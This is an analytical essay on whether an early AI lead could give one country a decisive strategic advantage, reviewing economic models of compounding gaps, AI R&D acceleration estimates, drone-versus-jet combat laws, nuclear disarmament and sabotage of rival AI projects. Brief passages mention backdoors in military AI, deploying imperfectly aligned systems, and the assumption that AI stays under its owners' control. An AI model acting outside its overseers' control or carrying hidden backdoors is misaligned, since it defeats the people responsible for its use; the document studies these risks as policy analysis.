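The evidence so far favours Kapoor and colleagues on whether agents can reorganise an institution. They argue that AI is far better at tasks with a checkable answer than at open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. Reorganising a ministry is also very open-ended. But the gap may not last, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

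The delay between a model's release and its routine use in similar organisations would be better evidence than arguments from history. If people set the pace, the delay should stay about the same across model generations, even in occupations that don't require a licence. If agents can do the reorganising, the delay should shrink with each generation, in old organisations as well as new ones. If new organisations are bypassing old ones, most of the gains should appear in young firms, while established competitors lose business to them or buy them. In an army, analysts could look for units that have lost whole layers of staff, or commanders whose promotion depended on running agents well. Growth in software licences and users would fit any of these explanations.

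The answer would also change which country has the advantage. If agents do the reorganising, a government can deploy AI faster by using more computing power, and the American lead in chips becomes more valuable. If people have to do it, money and chips help much less, and a country with adaptable institutions has an advantage that its rivals may need years to copy. That institutional lead could satisfy all four parts of the test for a decisive factor, as Germany's did against France. Nobody has yet shown that either the United States or China has such a lead.

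### When haste becomes a weakness

The Pentagon's strategy states that adopting AI too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, which do not reliably do what their users intend. The US Navy has adopted the same position in a plan to run AI agents on warships, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes obstacles in testing and evaluation as operational risks and says his staff are "blowing up" these obstacles.

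Whether he is right depends on the system. Let b be the benefit of using it for a month, m the number of months that skipping tests would save, Δp the resulting rise in the chance of a serious failure, and L the loss if it fails. Haste pays when

m × b > Δp × L

If skipping tests saves three months and raises the chance of failure from 2% to 10%, skipping them is worthwhile as long as a failure would wipe out less than about 37 months of benefit. A program that manages spare parts easily meets that condition, because a mistake causes a few weeks of confusion. A system that controls a power grid or identifies incoming missiles may not, since one failure could outweigh the benefit of decades of use. A single rule for all 378 uses would therefore be too slow for some and too risky for others.

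The danger is greatest where people cannot easily go back to the old way of working. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. Chinese military authors have similar fears about their own forces: hidden backdoors, attacks on computing centres, fake signals that deceive a system, and officers who stop looking for information their software has not shown them.

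Frequent updates make thorough testing harder. If an army installs every new model within 30 days and a proper test takes 90, its soldiers will have used each model for two months before the results arrive. Using the same model in every unit adds to the risk because a single flaw can disable them all on the same day, which rarely happens when units run different software. An enemy who has found the flaw can also choose when to exploit it.

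## How an early lead could compound or fade

Rivals have so far copied new AI models within months, but that may be too slow if AI makes technology in general advance much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead of months could then be worth as much as a lead of decades used to be. A few months later, he found a serious flaw in his argument. The flaw matters because others still reason the same way.

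### Leads in time and leads in ideas

Kokotajlo inferred from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years before. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and a fighter aircraft could usually keep destroying models from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. No state conquered the world, because other powers were never 30 years behind. But if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and technology companies sometimes have leads that long.

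The leader would have to keep its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up only a little, because the same kinds of people and institutions would be involved. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one laboratory. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if progress were continuous and many projects shared in it.

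In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose everyone makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is 300 discoveries, or three years, ahead. If dominance takes a 30-year lead, the leader needs to be 3,000 discoveries ahead. Now suppose AI speeds everyone up to 1,000 discoveries a year. The lead needed for dominance falls to three years, as Kokotajlo had said, but the leader's 300 discoveries now amount to a lead of less than four months, which is still only a tenth of what it needs.

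How an early lead changes depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that make all their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows. In the example, a leader that stayed three years ahead would end up with the 3,000 discoveries it needs. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, it is as if both cars had the same strong wind behind them. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks sharply.

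Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. He still thought that a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get far enough ahead, but he gave no calculation for the 30% figure.

### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma's RAND report turns the same question into equations. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them:

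- technology (x), or how good each side's AI is
- deployment (z), or how much work its economy gives to AI
- hardware (h), or how much AI it has the capacity to run

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. After any temporary head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

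x′ = ax + β min(z, h)

z′ = bz + ρx − τ max(z − h, 0)

h′ = ch + μy

where y is the gap in income per person. The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap would change by itself. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up, for example by copying. If a is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

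The other numbers describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), and better AI gets used more (ρ). Richer countries can buy more hardware (μ). If a country wants to deploy more AI than it can run, the shortage holds deployment back (τ).

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Here k is the gap in capital per person and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If investment responds quickly and costs the same on both sides, capital catches up with productivity and y is x + z. If hardware is scarce, h replaces z. Investment can be fast or slow and hardware plentiful or scarce, which gives four cases.

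| | Plentiful hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Gaps close if a + b < 0 and ab > βρ | Gaps close if b < τ, a + c + μ < 0 and a(c + μ) > βμ |
| Slow investment | Same conditions, but income responds later | Gaps close only if technology, hardware and capital are stable together |

A contest can move from one case to another, most often when deployment grows until hardware runs short. Slow investment delays a widening income gap but cannot by itself prevent one.

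Sytsma finds three ways a lead can compound. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI improves AI, so a is positive. In a *deployment flywheel*, a is negative, but use improves the technology and better technology increases use strongly enough that βρ exceeds ab. In a *hardware moat*, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. If investment is fast, this happens when βμ exceeds a(c + μ). Neither the flywheel nor the moat requires AI to do AI research.

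### An example on each side of the threshold

Suppose hardware is plentiful, investment is fast, and a and b are both −0.2, so ab is 0.04. The leader starts with technology 1.5 times as good as the follower's and 1.5 times as much deployment, which makes it 2.25 times as rich. If β and ρ are equal, each gap changes by (β − 0.2) times its own size every year.

| | β = ρ = 0.1 | β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
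| βρ (threshold 0.04) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Leader's income relative to the follower's at the start | 2.25 times | 2.25 times |
| After 5 years | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| After 10 years | 1.3 times | 9.1 times |
| After 20 years | 1.1 times | 400 times |

Both leaders start with the same lead, but one loses nearly all of it while the other pulls far ahead of its rival. The 400-fold gap is so large partly because the follower's catch-up effect stays the same however far behind it is. In reality, a country further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a gap that would otherwise widen forever could end up very large but finite.

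A hardware moat needs a great deal of investment. If the catch-up rates a and c are both −0.2, the gaps widen only if β exceeds 0.2 when the leader's reinvestment rate μ is 0.1, 0.6 when μ is 0.05, or 3.8 when μ is 0.01. Sytsma considers no value of β above 1. The range for μ runs from 0.003 to 0.1, meant to represent spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of its GDP. At these catch-up rates, a moat would need spending closer to that of a wartime mobilisation.

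### Half the runs end in a hundredfold gap

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the other half. Each run covered 20 years. The results for the shortest and longest head starts were:

| Head start and investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
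|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Across all 4,000 runs, the gaps closed in 21%, and the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower in 51%. The remaining 28% also count as divergent, but the leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gaps widened, but it made extreme outcomes more common. The leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

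Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion, 80 a hardware moat and two a deployment flywheel. Flywheels usually ran into a hardware shortage before reaching that gap. According to Sytsma's summary of the report, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

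These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The simulations drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. In this model any positive *a* makes the gaps widen, whatever the other parameters are, so the choice of range guaranteed divergence in those runs. In the other 1,500 or so, the gaps closed more than half the time, and only about 5% of runs reached a hundredfold gap.

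The top of that range also has a weak basis. Sytsma started from estimates that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the leader's gain. Software progress currently adds about 1.4 a year on a log scale, so the result is

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

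But this is the amount by which the technology gap would widen each year, while a is a rate that the model multiplies by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. A constant speed-up that only the leader had would widen the gap by the same amount every year. For an explosion, the leader's relative speed-up has to increase as its lead grows.

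### What a follower can do, and how soon

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, *full-stack denial*, restricts the leader's chips and supply chains to slow its research and hardware production. The other, *ecosystem containment*, uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

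| | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps in an intelligence explosion if the follower began early, but only 12% if it waited until the gap was fivefold. When it failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years, compared with 6.9 years when there was no explosion. On the slower routes, weak and medium denial also became less effective the longer the follower waited, but strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

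Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. The results support this for an intelligence explosion but are more mixed for the other routes, where a follower strong enough to impose severe restrictions can wait a little. The percentages for those routes are also less certain, because only about 80 runs reached a hundredfold gap without an explosion.

Denial does badly against explosions partly because Sytsma gave it a small effect. Even the strong version lowers a by 0.06, which would turn only about an eighth of the positive values negative. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more would stop more explosions, but the follower would need some way to impose it. The United States, as the leader, can impose export controls, but China can't ration Nvidia's chips in the United States.

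### If AI cannot replace everyone

The most important assumption is that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma adds AI labour to human labour, counting each unit of AI labour as between 1 and 16 units of human labour. Sytsma gets the top figure by assuming that AI works about four times as many hours as a person and is four times as efficient. With perfect substitution, machines can do every task, so a country never has to wait for people to do some of them. This is a reasonable description of AGI but not of most current workplaces.

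An appendix to the report relaxes the assumption. If q is the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, an extra 1% of AI labour raises effective labour by s per cent, where

s = q^ε / (1 + q^ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution from the first section. Suppose AI does ten times as much work as people. With perfect substitution, s is 0.91. With σ at 2 it is 0.76, and with σ at 0.5 it is only 0.09.

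Sytsma argues that the drag from imperfect substitution disappears as AI spreads, so a decisive economic advantage remains possible. The drag does disappear if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1 it gets worse as AI spreads, because people become the scarce input. The leader's extra deployment would add less and less to its income, which would weaken a hardware moat. An intelligence explosion could still widen the technology gap.

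The model also leaves out alliances, third countries and trade in goods, and assumes that AI stays under its owners' control. It tracks incomes but not military forces. A secure nuclear force would greatly change the position of a government with half its rival's income, but the model doesn't account for this.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson takes the economic argument further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one's share of their combined output stays the same. But once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with

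Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with outputs of 3 and 1, and k is 0.01.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 86% |
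| 30 | 30 | 1.43 | 95% |
| 33 | 300 | 1.49 | 99.5% |

The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, so it can only describe a limited period. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

The first difficulty is that countries that trade freely grow together, so the rest of the world could form a bloc larger than the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and would need more than half to outproduce all other countries combined. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%, but Britain started from a much smaller share, which is easier to multiply. The United States and its allies are a more plausible leader as a bloc, since together they already produce more than half of world output.

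A leader that stopped trading would also lose access to things it can't make by itself, such as advanced chips, which no country can produce entirely alone. Davidson replies that even if a sudden break cut everyone's output by two-thirds, the leader would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly if its economy were doubling every year or faster. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms. This reply assumes that the leader's losses are no worse than everyone else's, but they could be much worse if one missing machine stopped its chip production.

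Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, and the leader's own companies would want to sell to them. If American AI told workers in German factories how to build better robots, those robots and the factories that made the next generation would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. He thinks the most likely way for that to happen is for the United States and its allies to extend today's export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also block the sales.

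However, copying only helps followers if it is fast enough. If German engineers need a year to copy a machine that its maker replaces every month, their copy will be 12 generations out of date. But if Germany can buy or build AI nearly as good as the leader's, that AI can speed up the copying too. Whether diffusion protects followers therefore depends on their access to good AI.

A bloc that left everyone else behind might also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

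Factories and machines are harder to multiply than software. Davidson considers a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate nine doublings would take nine years. In a later note, he finds faster doubling more plausible if AI first improves itself well beyond AGI. A country that owned a quarter of the world's capital would need fewer than two doublings to overtake the rest, if other countries' capital did not grow.

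He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. That possibility is so remote that it should carry little weight in judging today's race.

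### What is compounding now

There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

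The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

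Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes coding agents as speeding up the company's research, though unevenly.

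Some forecasters expect the acceleration to continue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had recently given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

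A doubling in the speed of AI research is still far less than the 10- to 100-fold acceleration in Kokotajlo's original argument, which concerned technology in general. Even if all technology advanced twice as fast, his rule would reduce the lead needed for dominance only from 30 years to 15.

METR's finding also does not show that a is positive. It compares Anthropic with its own past, but a lead compounds only if the leader gains more than its rivals. If 1.7 replaces the fourfold speed-up in Sytsma's calculation, the technology gap widens by about 0.12 a year, or 13%, assuming followers get no speed-up. But Chinese laboratories can use AI models less than a year behind the best American ones for their research, so the true figure is probably smaller. An intelligence explosion may be starting inside the leading companies, but nobody has shown that it is widening the gap between countries.

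That gap is usually measured in time, which could hide such a change. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber skills by 6–10 months for most of 2025 and by 4–7 months in mid-2026. If frontier cyber skills now improve twice as fast, a lag of 4–7 months represents as much progress as 8–14 months did before. Followers could therefore be falling further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks.

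Evidence for a deployment flywheel is weaker because customer records soon go out of date and don't always reach the developer. No one has measured β or ρ, which Sytsma let range from 0 to 1.

An early lead could also compound through reinvestment, which is easier to observe. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing, and Chinese firms earn far less. But China is short of chips mainly because of export controls and the limits of its own factories, rather than low revenue. If either obstacle disappeared, Beijing could pay for far more hardware without waiting for its AI companies to earn as much as American ones.

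## How an AI lead would have to work against armed rivals

A country whose economy pulled far ahead of everyone else's would still face rivals with armies and, in several cases, nuclear weapons. The United States was in a similar position after the Second World War, when it had by far the largest economy and, until August 1949, was the only country with an atomic bomb. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to have its largest effects by strengthening or threatening the main functions of statecraft, such as deterring rivals and projecting force. The atomic bomb seemed likely to help with both, so the American monopoly is a useful first comparison.

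### Four years with the only bomb

The atomic monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. They were stored unassembled, and a team of about 40 men needed two days to assemble one. Only some 30 bombers could carry them, all in one unit in New Mexico. To hit Soviet cities, the crews would have had to fly from borrowed bases, through air defences, to targets for which they often had only old maps.

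In 1949 a committee of officers under Hubert Harmon, an air force general, examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The officers estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. They did not expect it to force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The American stockpile probably reached 133 bombs only a few months before the American atomic monopoly ended.

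President Truman regarded the bomb as a last resort and left the stockpile in civilian hands. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and he supplied the city by airlift. The American monopoly did not prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia that year either. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody can be sure that Stalin wanted to attack. American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

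On the four-part test, the atomic bomb was a completely unequal factor, since only the United States had it at first, and the Soviet Union needed four years to get one. But the bomb failed the test on conversion, because for most of that time the United States had too few bombs, too few ways to deliver them and no wish to start another war. An AI leader could be in the same position. Its models might design superb weapons before it had the factories to build them, a way to reach an enemy's submarines, or a government willing to attack.

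### Can cheap drones beat better jets?

In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They conclude that American forces should use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". A technologically weaker side could also use all of these against a stronger one, except mission command, which leaves local units to decide how to reach a goal.

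In one thought experiment about quantity and quality, 300 excellent autonomous jets fight 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. The winner is calculated using equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised during the First World War.

Let A be the number of jets and B the number of drones, and let a and b be the effectiveness of one of each. If every aircraft can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

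A′ = −bB and B′ = −aA

As the battle goes on, aA² − bB² stays the same. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers therefore wins a fight to the finish. This is Lanchester's square law. Under his linear law, losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

A′ = −bAB and B′ = −aAB

Now aA − bB stays the same, and numbers count only once. The two laws give opposite results.

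| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of 300 jets | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| Strength of 950 drones | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | drones, with about 304 left | jets, with about 194 left |

According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the square law fits direct fire, while linear laws fit ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire. In a narrow pass, only the men at the front can fight, so the rest of a larger army has to wait. Gunners who shell an area without seeing their targets hit more people when the area is more crowded, which cancels part of the benefit of numbers. The square law applies when a larger force can use all its weapons at once and switch targets as soon as it destroys one.

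It is doubtful that drones could do this against jets. The jets might see further and shoot first, or keep their distance and fight a few drones at a time. Records of the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War show that neither side gained the advantage that the square law predicts from massing aircraft. Drones that share everything they see and divide up the targets might come closer to gaining it.

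The drones in the example also have almost no margin. If the true rule raises numbers to some power between 1 and 2, the drones win only if that power is above about 1.91. Even under the full square law, they would lose to jets slightly more than ten times as effective. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* is therefore wrong to suggest that the swarm would win every time. It also describes the jets as killing nine aircraft for each one they lose. If they kept up that ratio, they would destroy all 950 drones for a loss of about 106. Under the square law, "nine times as effective" means that a jet does damage nine times as fast as a drone. Because drones outnumber jets, the jets at first destroy only 2.8 drones for each jet lost.

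Burdette and colleagues took the figure of nine from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. They suggest that this is about the largest advantage in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated rival. By the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would cancel it. A single comparison of aircraft from one war is weak evidence for an upper limit, especially if AI could speed up the design of better aircraft.

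Their argument about cost is stronger. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy about 1,400 robotic fighters. The robotic force would win unless each J-20 was more than 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter under the square law, or 4.7 times under the linear law. Robotic aircraft also need no pilot training and can spend years in storage, which lowers their cost further.

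The salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, describe missiles that arrive together, and *Drones and the Changing Character of War* discusses them alongside Lanchester's laws. In a simple version, a fleet that can stop 90 missiles takes 10 hits from a salvo of 100 and 30 from a salvo of 120. A fifth more missiles triples the hits, so a small advantage in production can matter a great deal once salvos exceed what the defence can stop.

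If Burdette and colleagues are right about mass, a country would need factories as well as good models to turn a lead in AI into victory. That would weaken the position of the United States, which leads in chips but uses far fewer industrial robots than China.

### Hiding, command and hacking

Many military planners have hoped that AI would let commanders see everything on the battlefield. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that misdirection techniques were winning instead. The RAND study, which Edward Geist wrote with six others, takes the same view. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would control decoys, produce fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead.

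Suppose an army hides 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys. The attacker's software recognises 90% of the launchers and mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. It picks out 180 targets, half of them decoys, and misses ten launchers. If the defender doubles the number of decoys, only a third of the targets it picks out are launchers. Better software would reduce both errors, but the defender could raise them again by improving the decoys.

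The RAND study also points out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This is a weak reason to expect hiding to win, because crew scheduling is also NP-hard and airlines find good solutions to it every day. The study's better argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

A shortage of information also explains why Burdette and colleagues expect AI to preserve mission command. Even a brilliant AI commander at headquarters would not know what a unit at the front could see, and the unit would not know the commander's other plans. Perfect communications would solve this problem, but an enemy has strong reason to jam them.

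Attackers currently have the advantage in cyber conflict because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could change this by writing code with fewer flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 63%. With ten flaws, it drops to 10%. But if AI also makes the attacker ten times as good at finding each flaw, the chance rises to 65%. Defenders also still have to protect old software, which better tools for writing new code do not repair. An AI system that guards a network is also a new target, since an intruder who takes it over may gain access to everything it protects.

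*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that people use "balance" to mean several things, including how easy attacks are, how much damage they do and whether they let one state coerce another. Coercion matters most for decisive advantage, because criminals could rob thousands more companies without giving any government power over another.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

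Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. The American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, two years would bring at least 20 years of ordinary progress.

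Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A state with a *second-strike capability* can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, and a leader would have to remove that capability to dominate it. In 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss three ways AI might do so: finding and destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the systems that command them, and shooting down whatever the rival managed to launch.

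Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons or blocking the order to launch them would each be extremely demanding. The attacker would have to find and track every submarine at sea and every mobile launcher, and hit them all before any could fire. A single missed submarine might carry a dozen or more missiles. Cutting off the rival's leaders would not be enough if crews already had instructions. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letter is kept in a safe, where hackers can't alter it.

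Missile defence would have to be far better against a nuclear attack than against a conventional one. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel with some 300 missiles and drones, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. If the weapons had been nuclear, about three would still have got through and exploded.

But an attacker could combine all three methods, so none would have to be perfect. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads. A surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 30. Disrupting communications prevents half of those from being launched, and defences stop 80% of the remaining 15, so three get through. If the surprise attack instead destroyed 99%, disrupted communications blocked 90% of the remaining launches, and defences intercepted 99% of the rest, the expected number getting through would fall to 0.006. Aschenbrenner in effect claims that superintelligence could reach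 figures like these, using sensors that find quiet submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for every missile.

But multiplying the percentages assumes that failures are independent. If one mistaken belief about the rival's procedures spoiled the attacks on both its submarines and its communications, the true risk would be much higher. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy, so it would have to risk its own cities on an untested calculation.

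North Korea is good evidence for the sceptics. It is decades behind the United States in almost every military technology and has a small nuclear arsenal, yet the United States has not tried to disarm it by force. The artillery within range of Seoul and the alliance with China also protect it. Still, a 20-year lead that was overwhelming against Iraq has not let the United States dominate a much poorer state with nuclear weapons.

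Whether the sceptics are right depends on how long the rival has to adapt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now, because an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, but warns that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to build ones that are safer from attack, and that a state without comparable AI would build them too slowly. A rival can add decoys or disperse its launchers quickly, but building new submarines takes years.

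Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore plausible if the leading side is several years ahead and its robot factories can produce sensors and interceptors in enormous numbers. The claim that a lead of "mere months" might be enough is much weaker. Months are too short to build and deploy most of the hardware, so the leading side would have to rely mainly on hacking or on small drone swarms that threaten the rival's leaders. Neither would reliably stop a submarine crew that already had orders to launch.

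### Why the follower might strike first

A rival can act before it knows whether the leader can disarm it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give its owner a strategic monopoly. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying data centres. They hope that if every state expects this, none will rush to build superintelligence.

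The rival's decision depends on what it believes. Let p be the chance, in its view, that the leader's project will bring domination, and let s be the chance that an attack would stop the project. Let D be the loss from domination, e the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and W the loss from that war. Ignoring other costs, an attack looks worthwhile when

p × s × D > e × W

Suppose the rival considers nuclear war twice as bad as domination. If secret sabotage has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of causing war, the rival will prefer it once p exceeds 20%. If a missile strike has an 80% chance of success but a 40% chance of causing war, it would be only just justified even if the rival were certain of the leader's intentions (p = 100%). If the rival's rulers think domination would be as bad as nuclear war, perhaps because their regime would not survive it, they will prefer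 the missile strike to doing nothing once p exceeds 50%.

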